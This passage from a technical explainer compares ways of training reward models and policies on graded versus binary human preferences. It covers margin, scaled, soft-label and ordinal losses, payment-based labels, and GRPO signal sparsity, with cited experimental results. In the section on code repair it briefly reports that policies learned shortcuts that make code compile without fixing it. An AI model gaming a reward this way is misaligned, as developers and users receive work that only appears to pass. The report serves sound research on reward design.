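The direction of one rater's grade is a sampled label that follows the Bradley–Terry model, because the grade includes that rater's own noise. If the developer averages several raters' grades before binarising, much of that noise is removed and the reward model learns an inflated gap. For example, with a true gap of 1, a single rater's latent preference is positive about 73% of the time, while the average of five raters' latent preferences is positive about 89% of the time, which raises the learned gap to about 2.1. The HelpSteer2 labels combine several annotators' grades, so a reward model trained on their directions probably learns somewhat inflated gaps.

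Automated judges often produce thresholded labels too. A judge that scores both responses and always picks the higher score will give a pair the same label every time, however small the difference. A developer who wants sampled labels can convert the scores into a preference probability and draw each label at random. If the judge estimates that 75% of people would prefer A, the label should favour A with probability 0.75. The labels will then have the right average, provided the judge's estimate is accurate. Using 0.75 directly as a soft label gives the same expected loss without the sampling noise.

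Some developers label every response from a strong model as chosen and every response from a weak model as rejected, without judging either. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the two responses are generated independently for each prompt, these labels fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The learned reward for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's. Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 60% of its responses and the weak one in 20%. Among pairs where only one response has bullet points, that response is chosen six times as often as it is rejected. If the responses don't otherwise differ, the reward model learns to score those with bullet points higher by log 6, or 1.79, even if no user cares about bullet points.

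## Training losses that keep the strength of preference

A developer with graded comparisons can train a reward model on the grades by changing its loss. Some losses assign a fixed number to each grade, such as 3 for "much better", while others estimate the distances between grades from the data. In published tests, using the strength of preference sometimes did not improve accuracy, and otherwise raised it by up to about four percentage points. The largest gain came from simulated grades, and no single loss did best in every test.

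### Margins, weights and soft labels

The plain Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(g), where g is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. Meta added a margin m to it for Llama 2 in 2023:

loss = −log σ(g − m)

According to Afsharrad and colleagues, Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a pair whose rewards already differ by 3 has the same loss as a pair with equal rewards and no margin, so training keeps pushing the first pair's rewards further apart.

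Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm when they trained reward models on HelpSteer2:

loss = −m × log σ(g)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This scaled loss has the same effect as including each "much better" pair in the dataset three times.

Liu and colleagues describe the Llama 3 rule, which keeps only the top two grades and merges them. This is equivalent to a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. After the merge, a margin can't differ between the two grades either.

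Soft labels replace the certain label of 1 with a probability p that depends on the grade:

loss = −p × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × log σ(−g)

Afsharrad and colleagues say that Apple used this approach for its 2024 foundation models. As an example, they give probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades. The best-fitting gap is 2.94 for a label of 0.95 and 1.10 for a label of 0.75, so it stays finite even if every rater gives the same grade.

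These probabilities are usually guesses. Liu and colleagues suggest defining them in the instructions to raters, for example by describing "slightly better" as a response that 75% of the population would prefer. That would justify a label of 0.75, but raters would have to estimate other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, which may be harder.

### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft labels all depend on hand-picked numbers and that none comes from a model of how people choose a grade. Their alternative applies the proportional odds model to the reward gap. HelpSteer2's seven levels, from −3 to 3, need six thresholds. The probability of a grade is

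P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − g) − σ(lower threshold − g)

and the ordinal likelihood loss is −log P(grade). Training adjusts the thresholds along with the rewards.

For the top grade, which has no upper threshold, the loss simplifies to −log σ(g − t), where t is the threshold for "much better". This is Meta's margin loss with a learned margin. The two losses differ on lower grades such as "slightly better", where the ordinal loss penalises a gap that is too large or too small, while the margin loss always decreases as the gap grows.

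Afsharrad and colleagues' second proposal, the all-threshold loss, adds up a penalty for each of the six thresholds. The penalty is −log σ(g − t) if the grade lies above the threshold t, and −log σ(t − g) if it lies below. Each term is the ordinary loss for a grade binarised at that threshold, so the all-threshold loss in effect combines the binarisations at every threshold. They present it as needing no model of the raters, but with this penalty it recovers the correct reward gap in large samples if the proportional odds model holds, because each of its terms does.

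Learned thresholds need regularising because a model can lower its loss by scaling up its rewards and thresholds together. Suppose a "slightly better" pair has a reward gap of 1, and the thresholds on either side are 0.5 and 1.5. The loss is 1.41. Doubling the gap and both thresholds reduces it to 0.77, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.01, although the model has learned nothing new about the responses.

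The researchers' penalty is λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. With λ = 0, the thresholds grew throughout training. Values below 0.1 made training unstable, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much. The best value lay between 0.1 and 5 and varied with the model and dataset. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden steps, and the researchers excluded checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from those periods. A developer using this method therefore still has to tune λ, but doesn't have to choose a margin for each grade.

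### One "much better" pair under each loss

Suppose a rater calls one response "much better" than another, and the reward model gives it a lead of 1. The table shows the loss for this pair and the push, which is how hard the loss drives the two rewards apart. It also shows the push on a "slightly better" pair with the same lead. The margin and the weight are each 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", the soft labels are 0.95 and 0.75 respectively, and the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5.

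| Loss | Loss, "much better" | Push, "much better" | Push, "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Soft label | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Ordinal likelihood | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| All-threshold | 3.46 | 2.11 | 0.11 |

The two pushes are best compared within each row, since a developer can offset a generally larger push by training with smaller steps. The plain loss pushes both pairs equally hard. The margin loss pushes the "much better" pair 1.8 times as hard as the "slightly better" pair, and the scaled loss pushes it three times as hard. The ordinal likelihood doesn't push the "slightly better" pair at all, because a gap of 1 is in the middle of the interval for that rating.

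Margins make much less difference when the model has the order badly wrong. If the preferred response scores 3 points lower than the other, the margin loss gives a push of 1.00 to a "much better" pair and 0.98 to a "slightly better" one, while the scaled loss gives 2.86 and 0.95. A developer who mainly wants to correct serious mistakes, such as a high reward for a dangerous drug dose, therefore has a reason to prefer the scaled loss.

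Wang and colleagues make a related argument from the loss values. They object that the margin loss is 2.13 for the pair in the table even though the model ranks it correctly, and suggest that such a high loss could lead the model away from correct predictions. However, training on this pair can only push the model to widen a gap that is already in the right direction, so any harm would have to come through other pairs, whose rewards depend on the same model parameters.

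### What happens to the reward gap

The losses also differ in the gaps they learn from many raters. Take four grades with thresholds at −1.10, 0 and 1.10, no tie option, and raters who follow the proportional odds model. With the same margins, weights and soft labels as before, the losses lead to these gaps in large samples:

| Loss | Learned gap, true gap 1 | Learned gap, true gap 2 |
|---|---|---|
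| Plain Bradley–Terry | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Margin | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Scaled | 1.24 | 2.42 |
| Soft label | 0.79 | 1.54 |
| Ordinal likelihood or all-threshold | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The last row assumes the correct thresholds and no penalty. The margin loss triples the smaller gap and multiplies the larger by 2.3, so it changes the gaps' relative sizes as well as their scale. This matters little to a developer who only ranks responses, but it would affect a policy trained on the rewards. In this example, three of the ways to keep the grades introduce bias, whereas discarding them only reduces precision.

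When raters disagree about what is good, the choice of loss can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose 60% of raters find A slightly better than B, and 40% find B much better than A. The plain loss puts A ahead by 0.41, and the margin loss by 0.40. The scaled loss counts each strong preference three times and puts B ahead by 0.69. The ordinal likelihood with the thresholds above also puts B ahead, by about 0.46, and soft labels do so by 0.12.

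Neither order is wrong in itself. A developer may want a strong objection from a minority to outweigh a mild preference from the majority, but a rule that allows this also gives more weight to raters who choose "much better" for even slight differences.

### A test with simulated grades

Liu and colleagues tested whether more grades lead to a better reward model. They used an existing reward model with 27 billion parameters to estimate the probability that people would prefer each response in a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. They generated four kinds of training label from this probability: the probability itself, a five-level grade (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1), a three-level grade (0, 0.5 or 1) and a binary label. They trained two small models with the soft-label loss, five times for each kind of label.

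The table gives the share of pairs that the trained models ranked correctly. "Familiar data" means held-out pairs from the same dataset, and "new data" means RewardBench.

| Training label | Llama 1B, familiar data | Llama 1B, new data | Gemma 2B, familiar data | Gemma 2B, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
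| Probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On familiar data, models trained on five-level labels scored less than half a point higher than models trained on binary labels, which is within the variation between training runs. On new data, the advantage was 4.3 points for Llama and 3.5 for Gemma, far more than that variation. Most of the improvement came from adding a single middle level.

This is good evidence that less noisy labels help a reward model generalise, but the simulated grades were much more precise than human ones. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A. The binary label was drawn at random, so it favoured A 70% of the time and B 30%. The three-level label could only be a tie (60% of the time) or a win for A (40%), even though 30% of people prefer B. The label's variance falls from 0.21 with two levels to 0.06 with three and 0.02 with five. Real raters who prefer B would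 say so on a graded scale too, so real grades would vary far more than the simulated ones.

The experiment also didn't binarise existing grades. If a developer dropped the ties from the simulated three-level labels and kept only the direction of preference, A would win every time in this example. These labels would show which response is better more reliably than the sampled binary ones, but would contain no information about the 70%. How well a reward model trained on them would have done is unknown.

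Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, provided the labels average to the share of people who prefer the first response. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee on how well training results carry over to new data. The theorem doesn't quantify the benefit, and human grades converted to guessed probabilities may not meet the condition on the average. In the example with a true gap of 1, soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75 average 0.69, whereas 73% of people prefer the better response.

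A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The clearest effect was on overconfidence. With no ties, Gemma's loss on held-out pairs, measured against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities, was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every pair even odds. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss fell to 0.60. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% with no ties to 84.9% with a quarter tied, but was below 83.2% when half or more of the pairs were ties.

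### A test with human grades

Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on human grades. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 HelpSteer2 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in four categories. The overall score is the average of the category scores. They also tried starting from a model already trained to predict the helpfulness ratings of individual responses.

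| Loss | Trained from the language model | Trained after learning the helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored 1.2 points higher than the plain one in the first case and 1.0 higher in the second. The margin loss scored the same as the plain one in the first case and 0.3 points higher in the second, so using the grades did not guarantee an improvement. The effect of scaling also varied by category. Without the helpfulness stage, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher on difficult chat comparisons and 2.7 higher on safety, but 1.9 lower on reasoning.

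A difference of about one point is weak evidence that one loss is better than another, because with 2,985 tasks and an accuracy near 92%, the standard error of a single score is about half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which of up to four checkpoints to report for each model. This makes all the scores somewhat too high and can favour one loss by chance.

The model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, as high as any of the models trained from scratch on comparisons. Its training data included no preference grades but kept the full five-point ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. Their results are consistent with this, but the ratings and comparisons came from different judgements and may differ in quality as well as detail.

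How the researchers cleaned the grades affected the results about as much as the choice of loss. Several annotators had graded each pair, with only moderate agreement (a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.49). The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and removed pairs where those three still differed widely. Keeping those pairs lowered the score of the best scaled model in the table from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using all the grades instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3.

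The scaled loss may have helped partly by reducing the influence of annotators' mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, and the scaled loss gives slight preferences less weight. If that explains most of the gain, a developer could get a similar benefit by filtering out doubtful pairs and then training on binary labels.

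### How well the ordinal losses did

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested each on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. This gives twelve results for each loss. They tried two versions of the ordinal likelihood. The symmetric version makes the thresholds for preferring the first response mirror those for preferring the second, while the asymmetric version learns all six separately. Averaging the figures in their tables gives this overall picture:

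| Loss | Average accuracy | Times best out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal likelihood, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Ordinal likelihood, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric ordinal loss performed best overall. Its average lead over the three older losses is between 1.8 and 4.3 points, close to the 2–5% that the researchers claim. But it scored lower in five of the twelve comparisons, once by 3.9 points, and the other two ordinal losses did worse on average than simple margins or weights. The results therefore support this loss more than they support ordinal modelling in general. A developer who could have known in advance which of the three older losses was best in each setting would have averaged only 0.2 points less.

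These comparisons leave out plain Bradley–Terry, so they don't measure how much accuracy a developer gains by keeping the grades. The only test that includes it is the one described earlier, of one Llama model on HelpSteer2, where it made 433 errors and the symmetric ordinal loss made 282. The difference is large, but it comes from a single setting in which the ordinal loss did especially well. In the main results for the same model and dataset, the ordinal loss also beat the best older loss by 4.1 points on RewardBench.

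The researchers used one random seed throughout, so the main tables don't show how much the scores vary by chance. Another experiment, in which they moved training grades up or down by one level at random, gives some idea. Accuracy on RewardBench ranged from 80.8% when they changed 75% of the grades to 84.6% when they changed all of them, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. The researchers treat these differences as too small to be meaningful, and by that standard many of the differences between losses are too small as well.

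The same experiment raises doubt about how much the grades contributed. Moving a grade by one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. Accuracy barely changed even when the researchers moved every grade by one level, except grades already at the end of the scale that couldn't move further. This would be expected if accuracy depended mainly on the direction of the preferences. When the researchers instead replaced half the grades with random ones, which often reversed the direction, accuracy fell to 75.7%.

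### Predicting the grade

A model that has learned preference strength should be able to predict the grade of a preference as well as its direction. Afsharrad and colleagues report that, on HelpSteer3 validation data, their model's prediction was within one level of the correct grade about 85% of the time and exactly right about 55% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the symmetric ordinal model was within one level 72.5% of the time and exactly right 29.7% of the time.

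According to Wang and colleagues, 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2 have an overall grade of zero and another 33% have a slight preference either way. Predicting a tie for every pair would therefore be within one level about 55% of the time. The ordinal model's lower figure, 72.5%, is clearly better, but the gap is smaller than it would seem without this baseline.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether developers could train with an older loss and fit the thresholds afterwards. This way, the margin, scaled and soft-label models' predictions were within one level only 37% to 49% of the time, which is worse than always predicting a tie. The researchers conclude that a model has to learn its rewards and thresholds together.

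Overfitting is another possible explanation. The thresholds were fitted to the reward gaps of training pairs, and models often give larger gaps to such pairs than to new ones. The margin model was within one level on 78% of the training pairs but only 49% of the test pairs. It had also trained for five passes, whereas Wang and colleagues found that more than one pass over HelpSteer2 comparisons caused overfitting in their much larger model. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test.

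### Do the ordinal model's errors really shrink?

In the same Llama test, Afsharrad and colleagues emphasised the size of the errors more than their number. The average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell by 87%, from 3.827 with the plain loss to 0.501 with the symmetric ordinal loss. These are raw differences, not adjusted for the two models' different reward scales.

Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would give it the same average error as the ordinal model without changing the order of any pair. Its largest errors would fall from around 20 to about 2.6, close to the ordinal model's largest of about 2.5. The two models' errors could therefore have much the same distribution on different scales.

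The scale is meaningful because both models convert a gap into a probability in much the same way. A gap of 3.8 implies 98% confidence in the wrong response, while a gap of 0.5 implies 62%, so the plain model was far too confident when it was wrong. But the ordinal model's smaller scale also makes it less confident when it is right. A model that gave every pair a gap of 0.01 would have even smaller errors and would be useless for judging strength of preference. Showing better calibration would require checking how often each model is right when it assigns, say, 90% confidence to a response. Training the plain model with a similar penalty would also show how much of the difference remains.

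### Inferring strength from other signals

A reward model can learn from the strength of a preference even if raters don't report it. Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank to infer strength from signals such as response time, since people often decide faster when one option is clearly better. Absolute times are hard to compare because some raters are slow and some prompts are long, so ResponseRank uses only the order of times within a group, such as one rater's answers.

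Suppose a rater chose quickly in one comparison and slowly in another, and the reward gaps in favour of the chosen responses are g₁ and g₂. The model assigns this probability to the observed order:

P = e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

The first fraction is the chance that the quick comparison ranks as the stronger, and the second is the chance that the slow one ranks above a reference point whose gap is fixed at zero. The loss is −log P. For a single comparison, P is just the second kind of fraction, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with others that don't.

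If both gaps are 1, this loss pushes the first gap up by 0.58 and the second down by 0.15. It requires only that stronger preferences have larger gaps, so the developer doesn't need to decide that "much better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better".

In synthetic data where response times did reflect strength, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a plain Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Real data were less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, and trained 30 times with each signal. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark:

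- Response time did not help. The annotators had also graded separate qualities and written justifications, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice itself.
- Stated strength ("clear" or "slight") raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The method can only learn from comparisons with different grades, and most groups had few of one kind.
- Agreement between the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 points. With this signal, ResponseRank matched the plain model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.

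The most useful signal was therefore how far the annotators agreed, which a developer can measure without asking for grades. Four binary labels for the same pair show whether the annotators split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, provided the developer keeps each label instead of storing only the majority vote.

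## What binary signals leave out when a policy is trained

Training on binary labels can favour a policy that makes responses worse on average. Suppose a new policy's responses are one step better than the old policy's on 60% of prompts and three steps worse on the other 40%. If raters always choose the better response, the new policy wins 60% of comparisons, but its responses are on average 0.6 steps worse (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6).

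The mean weights all steps on the rating scale equally, but the new policy is better only if a three-step loss matters less than 1.5 times as much as a one-step gain.

### When binary labels reveal the trade-off

A reward model can learn this trade-off if inconsistent choices reflect the strength of raters' preferences. Suppose one step equals one unit of reward and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. About 73% of them prefer the new response where it is one step better, and only 5% where it is three steps worse. A reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt learns gaps of 1 and −3, which average −0.6 across prompts. The new policy's win rate also falls to 46%, because raters misjudge its small gains more often than its large losses.

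Binary labels can hide the trade-off in at least two situations:

- Raters always choose the better response. The labels then show only the direction of each preference. If the developer caps the reward gaps at 4, the model learns gaps of 4 and −4, and the new policy's average change looks like +0.8.
- The losses are serious but hard to notice. If they are subtle factual errors that lead only 60% of raters to prefer the old response, the model learns a gap of −0.41 on those prompts, and the average change looks like +0.44.

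More labels would not help when binary choices measure how easily raters see a difference rather than how much it matters. Graded ratings would help only partly, because raters who spot an error could report a strong preference, but those who miss it could not.

### The argument for measuring strength

A policy rarely improves on every prompt at once, so training involves many trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 held-out examples while training a policy with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher than at the start.

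No training method can always find the best available policy if its data show only which of two responses is preferred. The proof assumes that the developer can rank whole policies consistently, that the value of a response to one prompt doesn't depend on the responses to other prompts, and that the labels contain no mistakes.

The proof needs only two policies and two prompts. Suppose the first policy gives better medical advice and the second writes a better poem. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the advice and the other cares more about the poem. They would supply identical labels, so any method must give them the same policy, which will be wrong for one of them.

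The theorem shows that every method must fail for some developer, but it doesn't show that failures are common. It also assumes error-free labels, so it doesn't rule out inferring strength of preference from inconsistent choices. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that inference separately. Nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two as equally important.

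As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, then training a reward model to predict these amounts. They prove that this method finds the best policy with unlimited data, provided the stated amounts are accurate and an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater.

Raters may not need to say exactly how strong each preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength is enough to recover the rewards up to their scale and starting point. To settle the opening example, a rater would have to show that the three-step loss outweighs 1.5 one-step gains, not just that it outweighs one.

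### What the payment data show

Whitfill and Slocum hired five people, who gave more than 25,000 judgements on prompts from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The raters stated how much they would hypothetically pay for the better response, and reported that this made each judgement 6–10% slower. They gave a high value in one example where the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and a low value in another where both responses adequately explained the term "nuclear family".

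The most direct experiment used two policies that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which policy they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, ordinary DPO, which uses binary labels, gave more weight to the rater's preferred policy 83% of the time, and a version that used the payment amounts did so 90% of the time. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the payment version was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. Preference strength clearly helped, but direction alone was usually enough to choose correctly between these policies.

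In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the labels. One policy learned from the exact reward differences and another only from their signs. The first achieved a 50% higher mean reward. This comparison unusually favours training on exact differences, because the differences contained no errors and each pair always received the same binary label, so inconsistency between labels couldn't indicate how strong a preference was.

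The results with real payment data were less clear:

| Measure | Binary labels | Payment amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payment version did better on important pairs and worse on stylistic ones, which fits the theory. However, both policies ranked pairs barely better than chance overall, and the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a weaker penalty, the payment version ranked 65% of pairs correctly and the binary version 50%. With a stronger penalty, both scored 34%.

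Whitfill and Slocum also report that the distribution of payment amounts is more peaked than a logistic distribution, and treat this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. That argument is weak because the model assumes logistic noise around each pair's reward gap, but the gaps themselves can have any distribution across pairs.

### Comparing one person's strength with another's

A common objection to measuring strength of preference is that one person's "much better" may not equal another's. Economists face the same problem with voting. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) explains that a majority vote counts the direction of each person's preference, while total welfare adds up strengths that must be comparable between people, so the two can favour different policies.

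Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem in their theorem by considering only the developer's preferences. Their data come from five people, however, so they divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. Suppose one rater values two improvements at $1 and $3, and another values two different improvements at $10 and $30. After scaling, the two raters' values are the same. This correction makes sense if the second rater is just more willing to spend money, but it removes a real difference if the second rater happened to judge more serious errors. Assigning prompts to raters at random would make the second explanation less likely.

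Whitfill and Slocum found about 67% agreement between raters on a small separate set. Each training example had only one rater, so scaling could not remove that rater's mistakes or unusual views.

Binary labels still involve a comparison between people, because giving every choice the same weight amounts to assuming that everyone's preferences are equally strong. A developer who distrusts comparisons between raters can instead compare the strength of one rater's own preferences, as ResponseRank does.

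### Groups that teach nothing

Developers also train policies on rewards for single responses, often just a pass or a fail. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If seven of eight responses pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.38 and the one failure has an advantage of −2.65. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy.

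With a 90% pass rate and independent responses, all eight pass 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. The table gives the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward:

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the group's standard deviation also sets the size of the update. If k of G responses pass, the update is

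√(k(G − k)) / G × (average direction that favours the passes − average direction that favours the fails)

The first factor is 0.5 when four of eight responses pass, 0.33 when seven pass and zero when all eight pass. Using solve rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight responses would provide no signal.

Developers can discard groups in which every response gets the same reward and sample new ones, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. At a 90% pass rate, this takes an average of 1.76 groups of eight responses for each useful one. Larger groups also help, but a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 69 responses for its average update to reach 95% of what a very large group would give, compared with 11 for a prompt with a 50% pass rate.

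Ordinal ratings can distinguish between responses that all pass. Suppose 45% of responses earn a 5, 45% earn a 4 and the rest earn less. If a pass requires at least a 4, 43% of groups of eight provide no training signal because all eight responses get the same score. With the original ratings, only about 0.3% of groups have this problem. Raising the cutpoint to 5 also reduces the share, to 1%, but the policy then learns to prefer 5s to 4s and no longer learns to prefer 4s to 1s. If the developer only needs responses rated at least 4, the policy has nothing important left to learn from a group in which every response passes.

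### Experiments with graded and pass/fail rewards

In one medical project, a pass/fail reward would have provided almost no signal. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied eight reward formulas to the same 6,000 responses, in 1,000 groups of six. Only 21 responses passed, so all six responses would have received the same pass/fail reward in at least 97.9% of the groups. A formula that rose linearly with the judge's score gave 62.2% of responses a reward above zero. The comparison does not show how well policies trained with each reward perform.

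Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small language model under different rewards to rewrite questions for a search engine. They measured how often the answer appeared in the top three results. They also recorded how many groups of eight rewrites from the untrained model contained rewrites with different rewards.

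| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No training, original question | – | 71.9% |
| No training, prompted rewrite | – | 67.9% |
| Pass/fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Search score in bands | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and expert criteria | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Training with the pass/fail reward did hardly better than prompting without training, and worse than using the original question. The full graded reward scored 6.0 points higher than pass/fail, but its expert criteria added new information as well as finer grades. The graded search score alone beat pass/fail by 4.0 points, but only equalled the original question. This score also rewarded rewrites for keeping the question's words, so the policy may have learned mainly to change the question less.

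The cutpoint probably also contributed to the poor result. Bansal and colleagues found that all eight rewrites failed in 18% of groups. If the 6.5% figure describes similar groups, all eight passed in about 75%. A stricter definition of a pass might have provided much more signal, even with binary labels.

In a code-repair experiment, a policy trained with a pass/fail reward solved almost as many problems as one trained with a graded reward. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, gave a repair 0 if the code didn't compile, 0.5 if it compiled but didn't fix the problem, and 1 if it compiled and fixed the problem. They then continued training from one checkpoint with either this reward or a binary version that turned 0.5 into 0. The graded policy solved 48.0% of 400 test problems and the binary policy solved 47.5%, a difference of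 two problems. However, 71.7% of the binary policy's individual edits succeeded, compared with 81.1% of the graded policy's. Both policies had already trained with the graded reward for 239 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained only on binary rewards would have done.

Li and colleagues also tried the lower cutpoint, which counted any code that compiled as a pass. The share of repairs that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stayed flat or declined slightly. They attribute this to shortcuts that make code compile without fixing it. The higher cutpoint gives no credit for partial progress, but the lower one causes a different problem by giving it full credit.

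Partial credit is most useful when the policy almost never succeeds. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a 40-step plateau, while one that started at about 0.5% failed. At these rates, 75% and 96% of groups of eight outputs would contain no successes and so provide no training signal. Clay and colleagues report that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Their detailed reward was based on the number of edits needed to turn an output into the quotation, which is much easier to measure accurately than the quality of an open-ended answer.

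### Why more signal may not be enough

A lack of groups with mixed rewards doesn't fully explain why policies learn slowly on hard prompts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) studied 156 prompts in training runs that discarded any group of eight responses with identical rewards. Slow-improving prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts on which the policy learned well. But 22% of the slow-improving prompts contributed at least as often as the average prompt on which the policy learned well. Every slow-improving prompt had a group with mixed rewards in at least one of the five runs.

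More grades can also make training worse. *CoRPO* (2025) compared a four-point scale with a ten-point one. The average score over 16 attempts at familiar tasks was 0.56 with the four-point scale and 0.37 with the ten-point scale. The share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts was slightly lower with the four-point scale (0.83) than with the ten-point scale (0.85).

One possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so seven responses scored 6 and one scored 7 give exactly the same advantages as seven scored 0 and one scored 10. If the judge can't reliably tell a 6 from a 7, a longer scale means that groups which would have tied, and so had no effect on the policy, instead train it on noise.

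A developer can also build a graded reward from several yes/no questions. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) found that a judge's overall ratings gave frequent but noisy rewards and led to unstable training. It worked better to ask the judge whether a response met each of several criteria and then combine the answers. The total distinguished a response that met most of the criteria from one that met few, even though each answer was binary.

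### Changes that one cutoff cannot show

Several yes/no criteria, like a single one, can miss changes in the latent scores behind the verdicts. Cole examines which changes in an automated judge's latent scores leave every verdict the same. One is a stretch, which multiplies each score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive number. Suppose the cutoff is 1 and three responses have latent scores of 1.4, 0.2 and −0.6. Stretching them by 1.5 gives 1.6, −0.2 and −1.4. The first response still passes and the other two still fail, although both are now further below the cutoff.

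The judge's underlying scores can be stretched by a different amount on each criterion without changing any verdict. Looking at which criteria pass together doesn't reveal the stretch, because each response still passes and fails the same criteria. A policy's failures could therefore get much worse on the underlying scores without changing its reward.

A third grade adds a second threshold. If scores above 0 and up to 1 receive partial credit, the stretch moves the second response from 0.2 to −0.2, and so from partial credit to a fail. In general, a stretch around one threshold moves scores across the other if some are close enough to it.

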